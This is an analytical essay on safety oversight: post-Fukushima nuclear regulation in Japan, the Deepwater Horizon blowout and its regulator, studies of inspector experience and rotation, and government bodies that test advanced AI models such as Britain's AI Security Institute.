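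The new authority soon made protection against severe accidents compulsory for old reactors as well as new ones, but its inspections were slower to improve. In 2016, four years after the authority became independent of the trade ministry, an IAEA review found that companies did not have to grant inspectors' requests for data and access outside the regular quarterly inspections, and faced no penalty for failing to meet safety requirements (reported by Insurance Journal, 2016). Inspectors mostly worked through a checklist of minimum requirements, which gave them little chance to use what expertise they had or to gain more. The authority promised a change in the law, and a new inspection system started in April 2020.

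In his chapter of the Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022), Okuyama describes TEPCO's own reform as only midway. He also points out that the public learned the details of the July 2008 decision from the trials of 2017 to 2019. The inquiries of 2012 therefore drew no lesson from it. Their remedies addressed a regulator that was too close to the industry and knew too little, but not a company whose managers overrule their own engineers and don't tell the regulator.

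### Staff on loan from the companies

The latest dispute is about where the authority gets its expertise. In *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (CNIC, 2026), the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, an anti-nuclear group, reported that the number of people on loan to the authority from private companies had risen significantly since 2012. Some came from companies that the authority regulates or from their subcontractors, and they worked in licensing departments and regional offices as well as in research. The group conceded that they were not a particularly high share of the authority's 1,064 staff.

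The authority's main safeguard is a rule that bars people on loan from work related to the company that sent them, and from any post in which they might approve its applications. This prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, but CNIC thinks a regulator should not put people on loan in its licensing departments at all.

Someone from a power company who reviews a rival's reactor can still affect their own employer, because a lenient decision could become a precedent if both companies use the same type of reactor. People on loan also expect to return to their companies, whereas the no-return rule was meant to stop officials from thinking about their next job in the promoting ministry. But they bring recent experience of working plants, which NISA badly needed and which takes years to teach. The authority could depend on them less by hiring experienced engineers permanently, as NISA did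 on a small scale in 2001, although many of those engineers would come from the same companies.

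## Deepwater Horizon: inspectors and managers on an offshore well

Japan's nuclear regulator had a policy of rotating its officials every two or three years. In April 2010, the oil company BP changed the managers of a difficult well in the Gulf of Mexico during the last weeks of drilling, and sent a substitute to fill one of its two senior posts on the rig. On the evening of 20 April, oil and gas came up the well and onto the Deepwater Horizon, the floating rig that had drilled it. The National Academies put the first gas alarms at about 21:47 and two explosions at about 21:49. Eleven workers died and 16 suffered serious injuries. The well leaked for 87 days, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Deepwater Horizon*, and nearly five million barrels of oil entered the Gulf.

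BP designed the well, called Macondo. Transocean owned the rig and employed most of the drilling crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement. Only a few of the 126 people on board worked for BP. Two of them, called well site leaders, took turns overseeing the work and had the final say on whether a test had passed. The regulator was the Minerals Management Service, part of the Department of the Interior.

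President Obama set up the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate. Most of what follows comes from its *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), by a team of lawyers under Fred Bartlit. They concluded that the cement at the bottom of the well had failed, and that better management would almost certainly have prevented the blowout.

### New managers and a substitute

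Until April 2010, the engineers who planned the Macondo well and the operations staff who drilled it reported to the same manager. At the start of that month, BP put them in separate chains of command. David Sims, who had led the engineers, moved to operations and became the boss of John Guide, who had been his equal. Gregg Walz, who had not worked on the well before March, took over the engineers. The lowest-ranking manager with authority over both groups was now Pat O'Bryan, the head of drilling for the whole Gulf.

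On 17 April, Guide wrote to Sims that last-minute changes had brought the well site leaders to their wits' end, and asked, "What is my authority?" Sims answered that he was about to leave for dance practice, that he didn't think anything had changed, and that they could talk in the afternoon. He later said he had taken the message as a sign of temporary frustration, and Guide's other emails that day support that interpretation.

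Bartlit's law firm, Bartlit Beck, points out in *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit* that BP made, in the weeks around the reorganisation, virtually all of the decisions that raised the risk. The timing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a team makes its final decisions about a well at the end anyway. But Guide and Sims said that decisions had become slower, and the team was already behind with its plans.

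BP also relied heavily on a junior engineer, Brian Morel, who had graduated in 2005. He drafted the procedure for closing the well, and Mark Hafle, a senior colleague who had worked on deepwater wells since 1993, seems not to have reviewed it closely. Morel's first draft, on 12 April, left out the only test that could show whether the cement was holding. Ronnie Sepulvado, one of the rig's regular well site leaders, told him the next day that they needed it.

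Sepulvado then went ashore for a course in well control, which federal rules and BP's own policy required. BP could have asked for permission to delay the course, but didn't. His replacement, Bob Kaluza, came from a rig in another field and had never been a well site leader on the Deepwater Horizon. The other leader, Don Vidrine, had been there only a few months. BP's guidelines required several managers to sign off when a project lost someone with specific knowledge of it, but the company did not get those approvals. When Kaluza briefed the crew on the closing procedure, he left out the test too, and Transocean's senior manager on the rig had to tell him to add it.

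Staff continuity had some value here. Sepulvado caught an omission that the engineers ashore had missed. A few days before the test, BP took him off the rig under a rule meant to keep well site leaders competent, and his less-informed replacement made the same omission.

BP had competent staff of its own, as Crawford's demanding customer must, but it didn't ask them the right question. One of its cement specialists had advised the team on other questions about the well, but nobody showed him the laboratory results for the cement. BP already had a February result showing that the cement had failed a stability test, and its engineers didn't review it. They had complained about the work of Halliburton's cement engineer and asked for his replacement, yet they didn't check his design closely while they waited.

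### What the test had to show

The Deepwater Horizon's last job was to seal the well and leave, so that another rig could later prepare it to produce oil. The cement at the bottom and the weight of the drilling mud that filled the well held back the oil and gas. Before leaving, the crew had to replace much of the mud with seawater, which is lighter.

The pressure at the bottom of a column of fluid, in pounds per square inch (psi), is about 0.052 times its density in pounds per gallon times its depth in feet. The mud weighed 14 pounds per gallon and seawater weighs about 8.6. The crew would replace the mud down to 8,367 feet below sea level, which would remove

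0.052 × (14.0 − 8.6) × 8,367 ≈ 2,350 psi

of the pressure holding back the oil and gas. BP's final instructions to the rig give the same figure. After that, the cement would have to hold on its own.

In a negative pressure test, the crew temporarily removes the pressure of the heavy mud above the well and watches what happens. They pump seawater down the drill pipe, which pushes the mud up above the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed. Then they close a rubber seal in the blowout preventer around the drill pipe. The seal cuts the well off from the heavy mud still in the riser, the pipe that connects the well to the rig.

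Next they open the drill pipe at the top, let fluid out until the pressure falls to zero, and close the pipe again. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero. If the pressure rises, or fluid keeps flowing, oil and gas are getting into the well.

### What the gauges showed

The crew started preparing at about 15:00. They pumped in a buffer fluid, made from leftover material for plugging leaks in the rock, to separate the mud from the seawater. As far as the investigators could find, nobody in the industry had used or tested such a mixture for this purpose. Once the fluid had passed through the well, BP could legally dump it overboard instead of paying to dispose of it ashore as hazardous waste. BP used 454 barrels, although about 200 is typical.

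These were the main readings:

| Time | What the crew did | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 16:53 | Closed the rubber seal | Drill pipe at 2,325 psi, about 700 too high |
| 16:58 | Let fluid out, then closed the drill pipe | Fell only to 260, then rose to 1,262 |
| 17:26 | Let out about 15 barrels, then closed the pipe | Fell to 0, then rose to at least 773 |
| 17:53 | Let fluid out through a second line, then closed it | Fell almost to 0, then rose to 1,400 |
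| After 18:40 | Tested the second line instead | Second line stayed at 0, drill pipe stayed at 1,400 |

Fluid leaking down past the rubber seal may have caused the first pressure rise. At about 17:10 the crew saw the fluid above the seal dropping. They tightened the seal and the leak stopped. But the pressure rose again at the next attempt, and about 15 barrels came out when a calculation would have predicted three to five. After the third attempt the pressure in the drill pipe reached 1,400 psi, roughly what the oil and gas would have produced with no cement.

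The "second line" was the kill line, a narrow pipe from the rig to the blowout preventer. BP had told the regulator that it would run the test on this line. For 30 minutes no fluid came out of it and the pressure stayed at zero, which on its own would have been a pass. But the kill line and the drill pipe led to the same space, so they should have shown the same pressure. The kill line read zero while the drill pipe read 1,400 psi, which meant that something was blocking one of them. The buffer fluid may have clogged the kill line, though a closed valve or frozen gas could also explain the zero.

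### "This happens all the time"

Kaluza, Vidrine and the Transocean drillers saw that the 1,400 psi pressure needed explaining. According to BP staff who were there, Jason Anderson, who supervised the drill floor, called it a "bladder effect". He said the heavy mud above the rubber seal was pressing on it and passing pressure into the well below, and that "this happens all the time". The driller, Dewey Revette, apparently said he had seen it too.

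Both men died in the explosion, so only the BP side's version survives, mostly in notes from BP's own interviews. Transocean has disputed it, but the three BP accounts agree with one another, and the investigators found nothing to contradict them.

Every expert Bartlit's team consulted said that the effect does not exist. Even if it did, it would not explain the pressure readings. Letting fluid out would have relieved any squeeze from above, so the pressure should not have come back each time. A squeeze on the space below the seal also could not have raised the pressure in one line and left the other at zero.

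Vidrine had doubts and kept talking about the 1,400 psi for so long that, he said, the crew found it "humorous". He was probably worried enough to insist on the second test, but he accepted its result. Kaluza reasoned that the effect must be real if Anderson had seen it so many times. Almost a week after the explosion, he was still defending the explanation in an email to O'Bryan, who replied with several lines of question marks.

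In the remaining hours, the crew began removing the rest of the mud, and no one noticed several signs that oil and gas were rising. Shortly before 21:00, Hafle, a senior engineer, called from Houston, where he had the well's data on his screen. Vidrine told him that there had been trouble with the test but that they had resolved it. Hafle apparently did not pursue the matter, so he also missed the failure, though this was an hour after the others had agreed that the test had passed.

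### Was experience enough?

The Transocean men were highly experienced, yet they argued most strongly for the wrong explanation. This is strong evidence against the idea that experience alone makes someone a good judge of safety.

One likely reason is that most cement jobs hold, so misreading such a test usually has no consequences that would reveal the mistake. A driller who attributes an odd reading on a sound well to a "bladder effect" will be right that the well is safe, and nothing will happen to correct his theory. After twenty such wells he will be more confident in it but no better informed. Nobody has established that Anderson came to believe it this way. Rickover's engineers also learned by long practice, but they had examinations, and colleagues who could reject a bad explanation before anyone acted on it.

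Neither company had trained its people to run or interpret the test. Transocean's well control handbook didn't describe it, and its crews were supposed to learn it on the job. Nobody on the rig had calculated what pressures or volumes to expect, although other BP well site leaders did so routinely. BP's instructions specified when to do the test but included no criteria for passing it or steps to take if it failed. Kaluza later admitted that they hadn't discussed failure. Even one of the investigators' independent experts had to find a description of the procedure in an academic textbook.

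Transocean argued afterwards that its drillers were tradesmen, not engineers, and could not be expected to interpret a complicated result. Bartlit's team were unconvinced, because the test amounts to reducing the pressure and watching whether oil or gas comes in, which drillers are trained to watch for during ordinary drilling. That is fair, but it also suggests that the men had most of the knowledge they needed and failed to apply it in an unfamiliar setting. A short written procedure with the expected numbers might have been enough.

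Four of BP's people ashore, including Guide and Sims, said they would have rejected the explanation and insisted on more testing if anyone had asked. Their statements are self-serving, but Bartlit's team believed them, and O'Bryan's reply to the email makes them more credible. O'Bryan and Sims, both engineers, were visiting the rig during the test, but neither well site leader asked them. BP expected its people to call if they needed help but did not require them to report the result, and Kaluza and Vidrine had been persuaded that they didn't need help. BP has apparently since made the call compulsory.

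Lessons from a similar incident on another Transocean rig did not reach the Deepwater Horizon's crew. On 23 December 2009, gas entered a well under one of the company's North Sea rigs while the crew was replacing mud with seawater. The crew had judged an earlier negative pressure test a success, but they closed the well in time. Transocean wrote two advisories about the incident in April 2010. It posted the first on an online system without alerting the Deepwater Horizon's crew, and sent the second, six days before the blowout, only to staff in the North Sea.

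Long experience did help with some things. Sepulvado and Transocean's senior manager on the rig, both veterans, insisted that the test take place. But experience didn't give the crew a way to tell whether a familiar explanation was true.

### One engineer for several hundred permits

About 600 people ran the Minerals Management Service's operations in the Gulf region. Roughly a fifth of them worked in its five district offices, an average of about 24 per office. In the New Orleans office, a single engineer reviewed between 25 and 30 per cent of all the Gulf's drilling permits, several hundred a year. At 300 a year, that would be more than one every working day. BP filed more than ten applications for the Macondo well alone.

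In one of these, on 16 April, BP asked to place the upper cement plug 3,000 feet below the seabed, although the rules allowed no more than 1,000. BP gave its reasons in 40 words, and the agency approved the request in less than 90 minutes. The official responsible told Bartlit's team that he had spoken to BP and understood that it needed the plug that deep to install a locking device at the top of the well.

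BP did not need to set the plug so deep. It planned to hang a long string of pipe below the device so that the weight would push the device into place. Shorter lengths of heavier pipe would have done the same, and BP had used them on two other wells, with plugs only about 1,500 feet down. The depth mattered because a deeper plug meant replacing more mud. By the formula above, a plug of the same length at the permitted depth would have removed about 1,800 psi instead of 2,350. A reviewer who had the time and knew how other crews installed these devices could have asked BP why it couldn't do the same.

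A larger gap in the regulator's rules was that they did not require a negative pressure test. On 17 April Morel asked his colleagues whether such a rule existed, because he couldn't find one. BP had promised a test in its permit application, but on the day of the test it changed the procedure without telling the agency. In 2006 it had sought approval for a similar change.

Most of the rules were the same for deep and shallow water. Some of the agency's staff saw risks in Macondo's design and said nothing, because they thought their job was to check compliance, not to give advice. One worried that he would be held responsible if his advice went wrong. Crawford had also told overseers to leave solutions to the people doing the work, but he expected them to report problems.

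The Commission found that the agency lacked the resources, technical training and petroleum engineering experience it needed. It also found a conflict of interest, because the agency leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's revenue from them, which gave it a financial incentive to promote the drilling it regulated. The official's account of the 16 April approval points to haste and trust in BP, and the official didn't mention revenue. The conflict may have caused harm earlier, when the agency was deciding how many engineers to hire and which rules to write.

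Bartlit's team wrote that more inspectors on the rig would not have prevented the blowout. That is probably right for inspectors who work through a checklist. The agency inspected the Deepwater Horizon on 1 April, found no violations, and did not notice that the blowout preventer lacked a current certificate. A second permit engineer with time to ask BP how it would know whether the test had passed would have been more useful.

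### Splitting the regulator

The Interior Department broke up the agency in 2011. One new bureau took over leasing, another took over safety and environmental enforcement, and a third office collected the revenue. The Commission had concluded that combining the duties "led inevitably to internal tensions and a confusion of goals" (quoted in Northey and Stevenson, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, 2026).

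The regulator also closed the gap in its rules with an interim regulation that required negative pressure tests and made companies submit the procedure and the criteria for passing with their permit applications. Under that rule, BP would have had to write down before the test that 1,400 psi was a failure.

Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, told Northey and Stevenson that the split had one large practical benefit. The head of the safety bureau now attended the department's regular leadership meetings, whereas before the split, safety had mostly come up after an accident. He added that a combined agency could give safety the same prominence if its managers wanted to.

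### Putting it back together in 2026

On 3 April 2026 the Department of the Interior (2026) announced that it would merge the leasing and safety bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration, promising better coordination and no loss of safety protections. Doug Burgum, the Interior Secretary, signed the order on 10 July, according to Stevenson's *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (2026). Mondaq's *Coming Full Circle* (2026) points out that the merger does not completely recreate the old agency, because revenue collection stays in its own office. The new agency will lease the seabed, police activity there, and regulate a new industry, deep-sea mining.

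The two offshore bureaus that the Trump administration is moving to reunify had 1,500 full-time staff under President Biden and about 1,000 in 2026, and the administration has proposed 874. Many left through buyouts and early retirement, which tend to remove the longest-serving staff first. Meanwhile, the 2025 budget law requires 30 new lease sales in the Gulf (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*). About 95 per cent of American offshore production now comes from deep water.

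The case for the merger is that the two bureaus duplicate each other's administration, and that the savings could pay for people in the field. E&E News' *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* quotes Burgum as saying he wants "more inspectors". The Commission's lead investigator, however, called the plan "exceedingly reckless". Cruickshank expects no shortage of staff until companies start projects on the new leases, and thinks the agency could reassign former offshore wind staff. But a wind permitting specialist would need a good deal of training before reviewing a deepwater well.

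Justin Miller, who had led the safety bureau's Alaska office since 2022, warned publicly that he had too few people to oversee even the existing drilling. He went on leave days after the press reported his warning. Northey and Stevenson write that the administration put him on leave, but Bikales and Lefebvre (2026), in *Alaska offshore oil safety regulator on leave after warning of staffing shortfall*, could not establish whether the leave was voluntary.

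On 8 July four Democratic members of Congress asked GAO to examine whether the new agency will have the staff and scientific expertise for its job, in a letter published by the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee (2026). Seven weeks later the agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, was preparing to leave for Halliburton (Patteson, 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*), the company that cemented the Macondo well.

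## Statistical studies of inspectors' experience and rotation

Most of the cases so far drew attention because something went badly wrong. Investigators found inexperienced officials, vacant posts and misplaced trust at one regulator or owner, but couldn't say how many plants with the same weaknesses operated without trouble. Larger samples can help answer that. Since the late 1980s, economists and management researchers have compared thousands of inspections by people who differed in training, length of service and familiarity with the plant.

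### What a clean record means

An inspection record counts only the violations that an inspector noticed and wrote down, so a short list may mean a safe plant or a weak inspector. If a plant has *v* violations and the inspector notices each one with probability *d*, the record will show about *v* × *d* of them. For example, an inspector who catches 30 per cent of ten violations records three, the same number as an inspector who catches 75 per cent of four.

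Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, analysed more than a thousand inspections by the NRC. He modelled the violations in each period as a Poisson count, the usual model for events that happen independently at some average rate, and extended the model to cover violations that inspectors missed and violations that persisted from one inspection to the next. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and its Detection*, took a similar approach to tax returns, with one equation for how much people evaded and another for the fraction that examiners detected.

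The method needs different inspectors to visit the same plants. If one inspector records six violations on average and another records three at the same plants, the second's detection rate is probably half the first's. This gives only the ratio, since the actual rates could be 80 and 40 per cent or 20 and 10. Violations that persist help to estimate the rates themselves, because a fault found in June may have been there, undetected, at an inspection in January. The method assumes that the stricter inspector's extra violations are real. If an agency never moved its inspectors between plants, it would find it very hard to tell whether a low violation count reflected a good plant or a lenient inspector.

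Feinstein found significant differences among individual NRC inspectors and, later, among workplace safety inspectors. Giving several people the same cracks to look for measures detection more directly. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) reports such a comparison of five inspectors. The depth at which a crack became detectable differed by about 6 microns between two of them, which the paper treats as large enough to matter in practice.

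Inspectors can also miss problems in activities they don't audit. In its review of the NRC's performance in 2010, the Union of Concerned Scientists estimated that the agency audits about 5 per cent of plant activities a year. Judgment affects what inspectors notice in the activities they do audit. In 2013, GAO found that the agency's four regional offices differed in how they identified and resolved findings, and the NRC agreed to look into the causes.

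The same ambiguity affects the agency's recent proposal to cut back inspections. KEYT reported that Jeremy Groom, acting director of the agency's reactor office, told staff in a video that work on security, radiation protection and emergency preparedness didn't "yield a lot of findings" because companies now manage these areas well. He may be right, but there would also be few findings if inspectors were poor at detecting problems there, so the agency needs other evidence, such as a second team's results at the same plants.

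### General expertise

Macher, Mayo and Nickerson (2011), in *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap*, studied drug factories that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects. An earlier draft, *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, covers 14,162 inspections of 3,753 plants by 783 investigators between 1990 and 2003. They used a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate the chance that an inspection would end in official action, the most serious of three possible results. The model controlled for the type of drug, the plant's complexity, the result of its previous inspection and the reason for the current one.

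Even then, the outcome depended a good deal on which investigator did the inspection. About 18 per cent of the investigators compared differed significantly from the average, and the one with the largest effect raised the chance of official action by 44 percentage points. Recent practice also mattered. An investigator with ten inspections in the previous twelve months was 20 percentage points more likely to find grounds for official action than one with five, and an investigator with fifteen was 24 points more likely. Inspections from the year before that brought no such gain, which the draft attributes to forgetting. Busy investigators may differ from others in ways unrelated to practice, though the model included a separate effect for each of the most active ones.

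Training had mixed effects. Investigators who had taken a course on sterilisation were 26 percentage points more likely to find grounds for official action, while those who had taken a course on making active ingredients were 33 points less likely. A course on inspections before a drug's approval also lowered the chance, though the evidence for that was weaker. Trained investigators who call for action less often may have learned which departures are harmless, or may have become too ready to accept a company's explanation, and it isn't possible to tell which from the number of sanctions.

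Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. The audits were done by a private company that checks working conditions at the suppliers of multinational brands. They compared each factory with itself over time. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it was probably not sending its strictest auditors to the worst factories.

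Teams with a longer-serving member recorded more violations, but the gain shrank with each year of service. The estimated coefficients were 0.07 for years of service and −0.004 for years of service squared, which puts the peak at roughly nine years. Teams recorded about 0.14 more violations, against an average of 6.5, for each extra training course their best-trained member had taken. A graduate degree made no measurable difference. This is a mild reason to doubt the Safety Board staff's method of judging the Department of Energy's recruits largely by their résumés, although a degree probably matters more in criticality safety than in checking fire exits.

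In the most recent study of nuclear plants, *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025) found that the NRC tends to assign less experienced inspectors to plants farther from its regional offices. Doubling an inspector's experience raised the plant staff's emergency training scores by 0.3 percentage points. They valued this gain at about $1.2 billion a year in avoided revenue losses across the industry. A 2024 version of the paper also reported more safety incidents at the distant plants.

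Training scores are a better measure than violation counts in one respect, because a sharper inspector doesn't lower a plant's score simply by noticing more. But 0.3 points is a small effect, and $1.2 billion is a large extrapolation from it. Distant plants may also differ in other ways, such as how easily they recruit staff.

Inexperience might matter because less experienced inspectors can have trouble spotting a fault or judging how serious it is, according to earlier findings cited in *Field Operators’ Visual Inspection Practices in the Operating Finnish Nuclear Power Plants*, an interview study of five operators.

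### Familiarity with one plant

An inspector can have years of experience and still be new to a site. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) measured site experience and general experience separately by counting an investigator's earlier visits to the same plant and to other plants. They studied medical device factories over seven years and used recalls of defective products as their outcome. Ball explained in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that fewer violations on a later visit might just mean the plant has improved, while recalls are hard to manipulate.

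The sample included 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants, according to the journal's press release in DOTmed (2017). The researchers used a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the rate of recalls. Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, the rate was 21 per cent higher after the second visit and 57 per cent higher after the third. The third-visit figure is less certain because the sample had only 171 third visits, compared with 3,197 first visits. In most versions of the model, experience at other plants had almost no effect.

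In the online appendix, neither a plant's previous result nor its recent recalls predicted how often the same investigator had been there. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose because the FDA sent the same investigator back to troubled plants. The pattern also held among routine inspections alone.

Each back-to-back return by the same investigator was associated with a recall rate about 20 per cent higher, while each return after a colleague had inspected the plant in between was associated with a rate about 40 per cent lower. Both groups of investigators knew the plant from earlier visits, which is evidence against another objection, that a recall might be a sign of good inspection because an investigator who knows the plant finds the defect that prompts it. The 40 per cent figure is rough, because only 423 of the 1,570 repeat visits followed a colleague's inspection and plants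 that saw several investigators may have differed in other ways.

Returning investigators called for official action about as often as newcomers did, so obvious leniency doesn't explain the result. Siemsen suggested that managers who have got to know an investigator may relax their standards. Plants with no adverse findings had a recall rate about a third lower than plants facing official action, which gives Groom's argument some support, but the difference shrank with repeat visits by the same investigator. Ball and his colleagues proposed rotating investigators, or at least scheduling them so that nobody inspects the same plant twice in a row. They estimated that rotation would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20 per cent, an estimate that assumes the repeat visits caused the extra recalls.

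Short and colleagues also found 4 per cent fewer violations, about 6.2 instead of 6.5, when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. They allowed for the tendency of successive audits of a factory to find fewer violations anyway. Audits paid for by the factory or its agent recorded 8 per cent fewer violations than those paid for by the buyer. Some managers at auditing companies told the researchers that sending the same person back made the audit quicker and cheaper.

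Jin and Lee studied restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported 12.7 to 17.5 per cent more violations than a repeat inspector did on a second visit, and the gap was wider when the previous inspector had been there more often. Part of the gap came from differences in strictness. In another version, which allowed for strictness, Jin and Lee still found a gap of 13 to 18 per cent, probably, they thought, because inspectors pay more attention on a first visit.

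### When a newcomer finds more

A plant can gain more from a second visit by a weaker inspector than from a return visit by its regular one. Suppose a plant has 100 faults and its regular inspector finds 60, which the plant then repairs. If she always misses the same 40, perhaps because she never looks behind a certain panel, her second visit finds nothing new. If a newcomer who finds only 40 per cent of faults makes the second visit instead, and what he misses is unrelated to what she misses, he finds 16 of the remaining 40 and the total rises to 76.

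In general, if the first inspector finds a share *p* and the second visitor finds a share *r* of what is left, the total is

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*.

The comparison therefore depends only on *r*, and a newcomer does better whenever his *r* is higher than the regular inspector's would be on a second try. The total changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Second visit | Share of the missed faults found | Total found |
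|---|---|---|
| Regular inspector, who always misses the same faults | 0% | 60% |
| Regular inspector, who misses faults by chance | 60% | 84% |
| Newcomer, whose misses are unrelated to hers | 40% | 76% |
| Newcomer with the same training and mostly the same blind spots | 10% | 64% |

If the regular inspector misses faults only by chance, for example because she ran out of time, it is better to send her back than to send a newcomer. A newcomer also helps much less if he took the same course and learned from the same colleagues as she did. An extra inspector at Davis-Besse with the same beliefs as the others would have had an *r* close to zero for the hole in the vessel head.

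The example also assumes that no new faults appear between visits. Suppose 100 do, and the regular inspector can see 60 per cent of them. On the second visit she would find 60 faults, while a newcomer would find 56, made up of 40 new faults and 16 old ones. But the faults she can't see accumulate, and by the third visit there would be 80 of them, along with another 100 new faults. She would again find 60, while a newcomer would find 72. Under these assumptions, an agency should keep an inspector in place for more than one visit and then move her.

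A simple count treats all faults as equally serious, which is rarely true in a dangerous plant. If the regular inspector's experience helps her find the one fault that could cause a disaster, her inspection is more useful than that of a newcomer who finds 16 more minor faults.

Rotating inspectors can also discourage improvements. Macher and colleagues reported that the FDA tries to vary which investigator visits a plant, to prevent regulatory capture. The resulting verdicts look inconsistent to the companies. Manufacturers and investigators both told the researchers that companies hesitate to improve a process, because a change may lead a new investigator to object to something the last one accepted. A reactor owner might put off a safety improvement for the same reason.

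### An agency's memory

A regulator also has knowledge in its files, its handovers and the colleagues an inspector can telephone, whichever inspector visits. None of these researchers measured it. Short and colleagues counted years of service and Ball's team counted visits, but neither had data on what an incoming inspector learned from the previous one. The low recall rates when an investigator returned after a colleague could partly reflect shared reports, or two people noticing different problems.

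Memory of this kind matters most where turnover is fast, as it was at American reactors in the 1990s. In 1997 the NRC reported that resident inspectors had been at their current sites for an average of 1.36 years and senior residents for 2.13, both down since 1994. If people arrived and left at a steady rate and stayed for similar periods, a full stay would be about twice as long, or roughly three and four years. The limit on a stay was five years at the time, so it can't have been why most of them left. Raising it would have done little for continuity unless inspectors also had reasons to stay.

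A researcher could test the value of handovers by comparing new inspectors who overlapped with their predecessors to those who took over a vacant post. Davis-Besse had such vacancies, but one plant is not enough to estimate a rate.

### From drug plants and clothing factories to reactors

The evidence on returning inspectors comes from settings where contact is brief. Drug plants in the FDA sample went about 500 days between inspections on average, so an investigator on a third visit has spent little time there. An NRC resident inspector is at the plant daily for up to seven years. The loss of attention might be worse after so much contact, or it might happen mostly early and then level off. The restaurant and device results don't cover enough contact to show which.

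Newcomers also have an easier job in a clothing factory than at a reactor. The auditors studied by Short and colleagues looked for things like blocked exits and missing first-aid supplies, which a newcomer can spot on the first day. A newcomer who finds rust in a radiation filter can't tell what it means without knowing how often that filter usually needs changing. In the terms of the worked example, a newcomer's *r* is probably lower at a reactor, and the regular inspector's may be higher because she learns more about the plant between visits.

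Medical-device plants produced enough recalls for statistical analysis, but reactor accidents are far too rare. Researchers who study nuclear plants have to use violations, smaller incidents or training scores instead, and nobody knows exactly how these relate to the chance of a meltdown.

The familiarity effect probably runs in the same direction at high-hazard facilities, though the percentages from these studies shouldn't be applied there. The effect appeared in restaurants, clothing factories and device plants under quite different rules, and it fits what happened with the clogged filters at Davis-Besse.

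These results support moving inspectors between plants while they remain inspectors. Japan's rotation, by contrast, could take officials out of nuclear safety altogether, which deprives an agency of general expertise as well as familiarity with particular plants. If the drug-plant results are a guide, an official who returned to inspection after two years elsewhere would have lost much of the benefit of earlier practice.

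## Who oversees advanced AI, in governments and in companies

Governments have inspected nuclear reactors for decades, but the first public bodies for testing advanced AI date from 2023. Researchers therefore do not have thousands of AI inspections to analyse. They can more easily establish what powers and staff these bodies have, how often their leaders change, and who makes the decisions inside AI companies.

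They examine models, which are programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text and other data to write, reason and operate computers. Such models power ChatGPT and Claude. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, make the strongest ones. Before releasing a model, a company's staff usually test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it deceives its users. Government specialists may also run their own tests before release if the company gives them access.

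### Britain's testers have expertise but no legal powers

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), the minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud.

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute listed more than 100 technical staff. Its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The institute's budget is about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *The UK has already built the watchdog*. In October the government promised another £120 million, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

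The institute has hired these people although it pays less than industry, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Its adverts in 2025 offered researchers between about £65,000 and £145,000 a year. That December, OpenAI offered $555,000 plus shares for someone to run its work on catastrophic risks. The comparison is rough because the OpenAI post was a senior one, but it shows what an experienced specialist might give up. The institute's hiring supports Crawford's view that a government can recruit good technical people. It is too early to know whether they will stay, because nobody can have worked there for much more than three years.

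The institute can't make companies hand over their models. They share them under voluntary agreements, and in September 2026 this arrangement broke down for a while. Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access came back after 17 days. Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, but the institute disclosed that Anthropic, which makes Claude, had told it no organisation outside the United States could use its Mythos 5.1 model. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced in October that testing had resumed. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, quotes his warning that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any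 outcome".

Seventeen days is a short time, but if the institute lost access to new models for longer, it would soon have less expertise to offer if AI testers lose the benefit of practice as quickly as American drug inspectors seem to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to depend less on testing models before release and to spend more effort on standards and tools for private testing firms. That would protect it in future disputes with Washington, but its advice on standards would be much less valuable if its staff stopped working on the newest models.

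In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) but pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or any action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's. The committee wants a regulator separate from the institute, with powers to order independent checks, pause risky training and stop a release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The institute would supply the technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk to accept.

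Splitting the roles protects the institute's relationship with the companies, which might be less open with a body that could punish them. It also risks repeating Japan's separation of tsunami specialists from the officials with legal power. The new regulator would need enough experts of its own to understand the institute's reports. The Royal Statistical Society told the AI minister in August that the country's regulatory framework had developed faster than the ability to evaluate AI.

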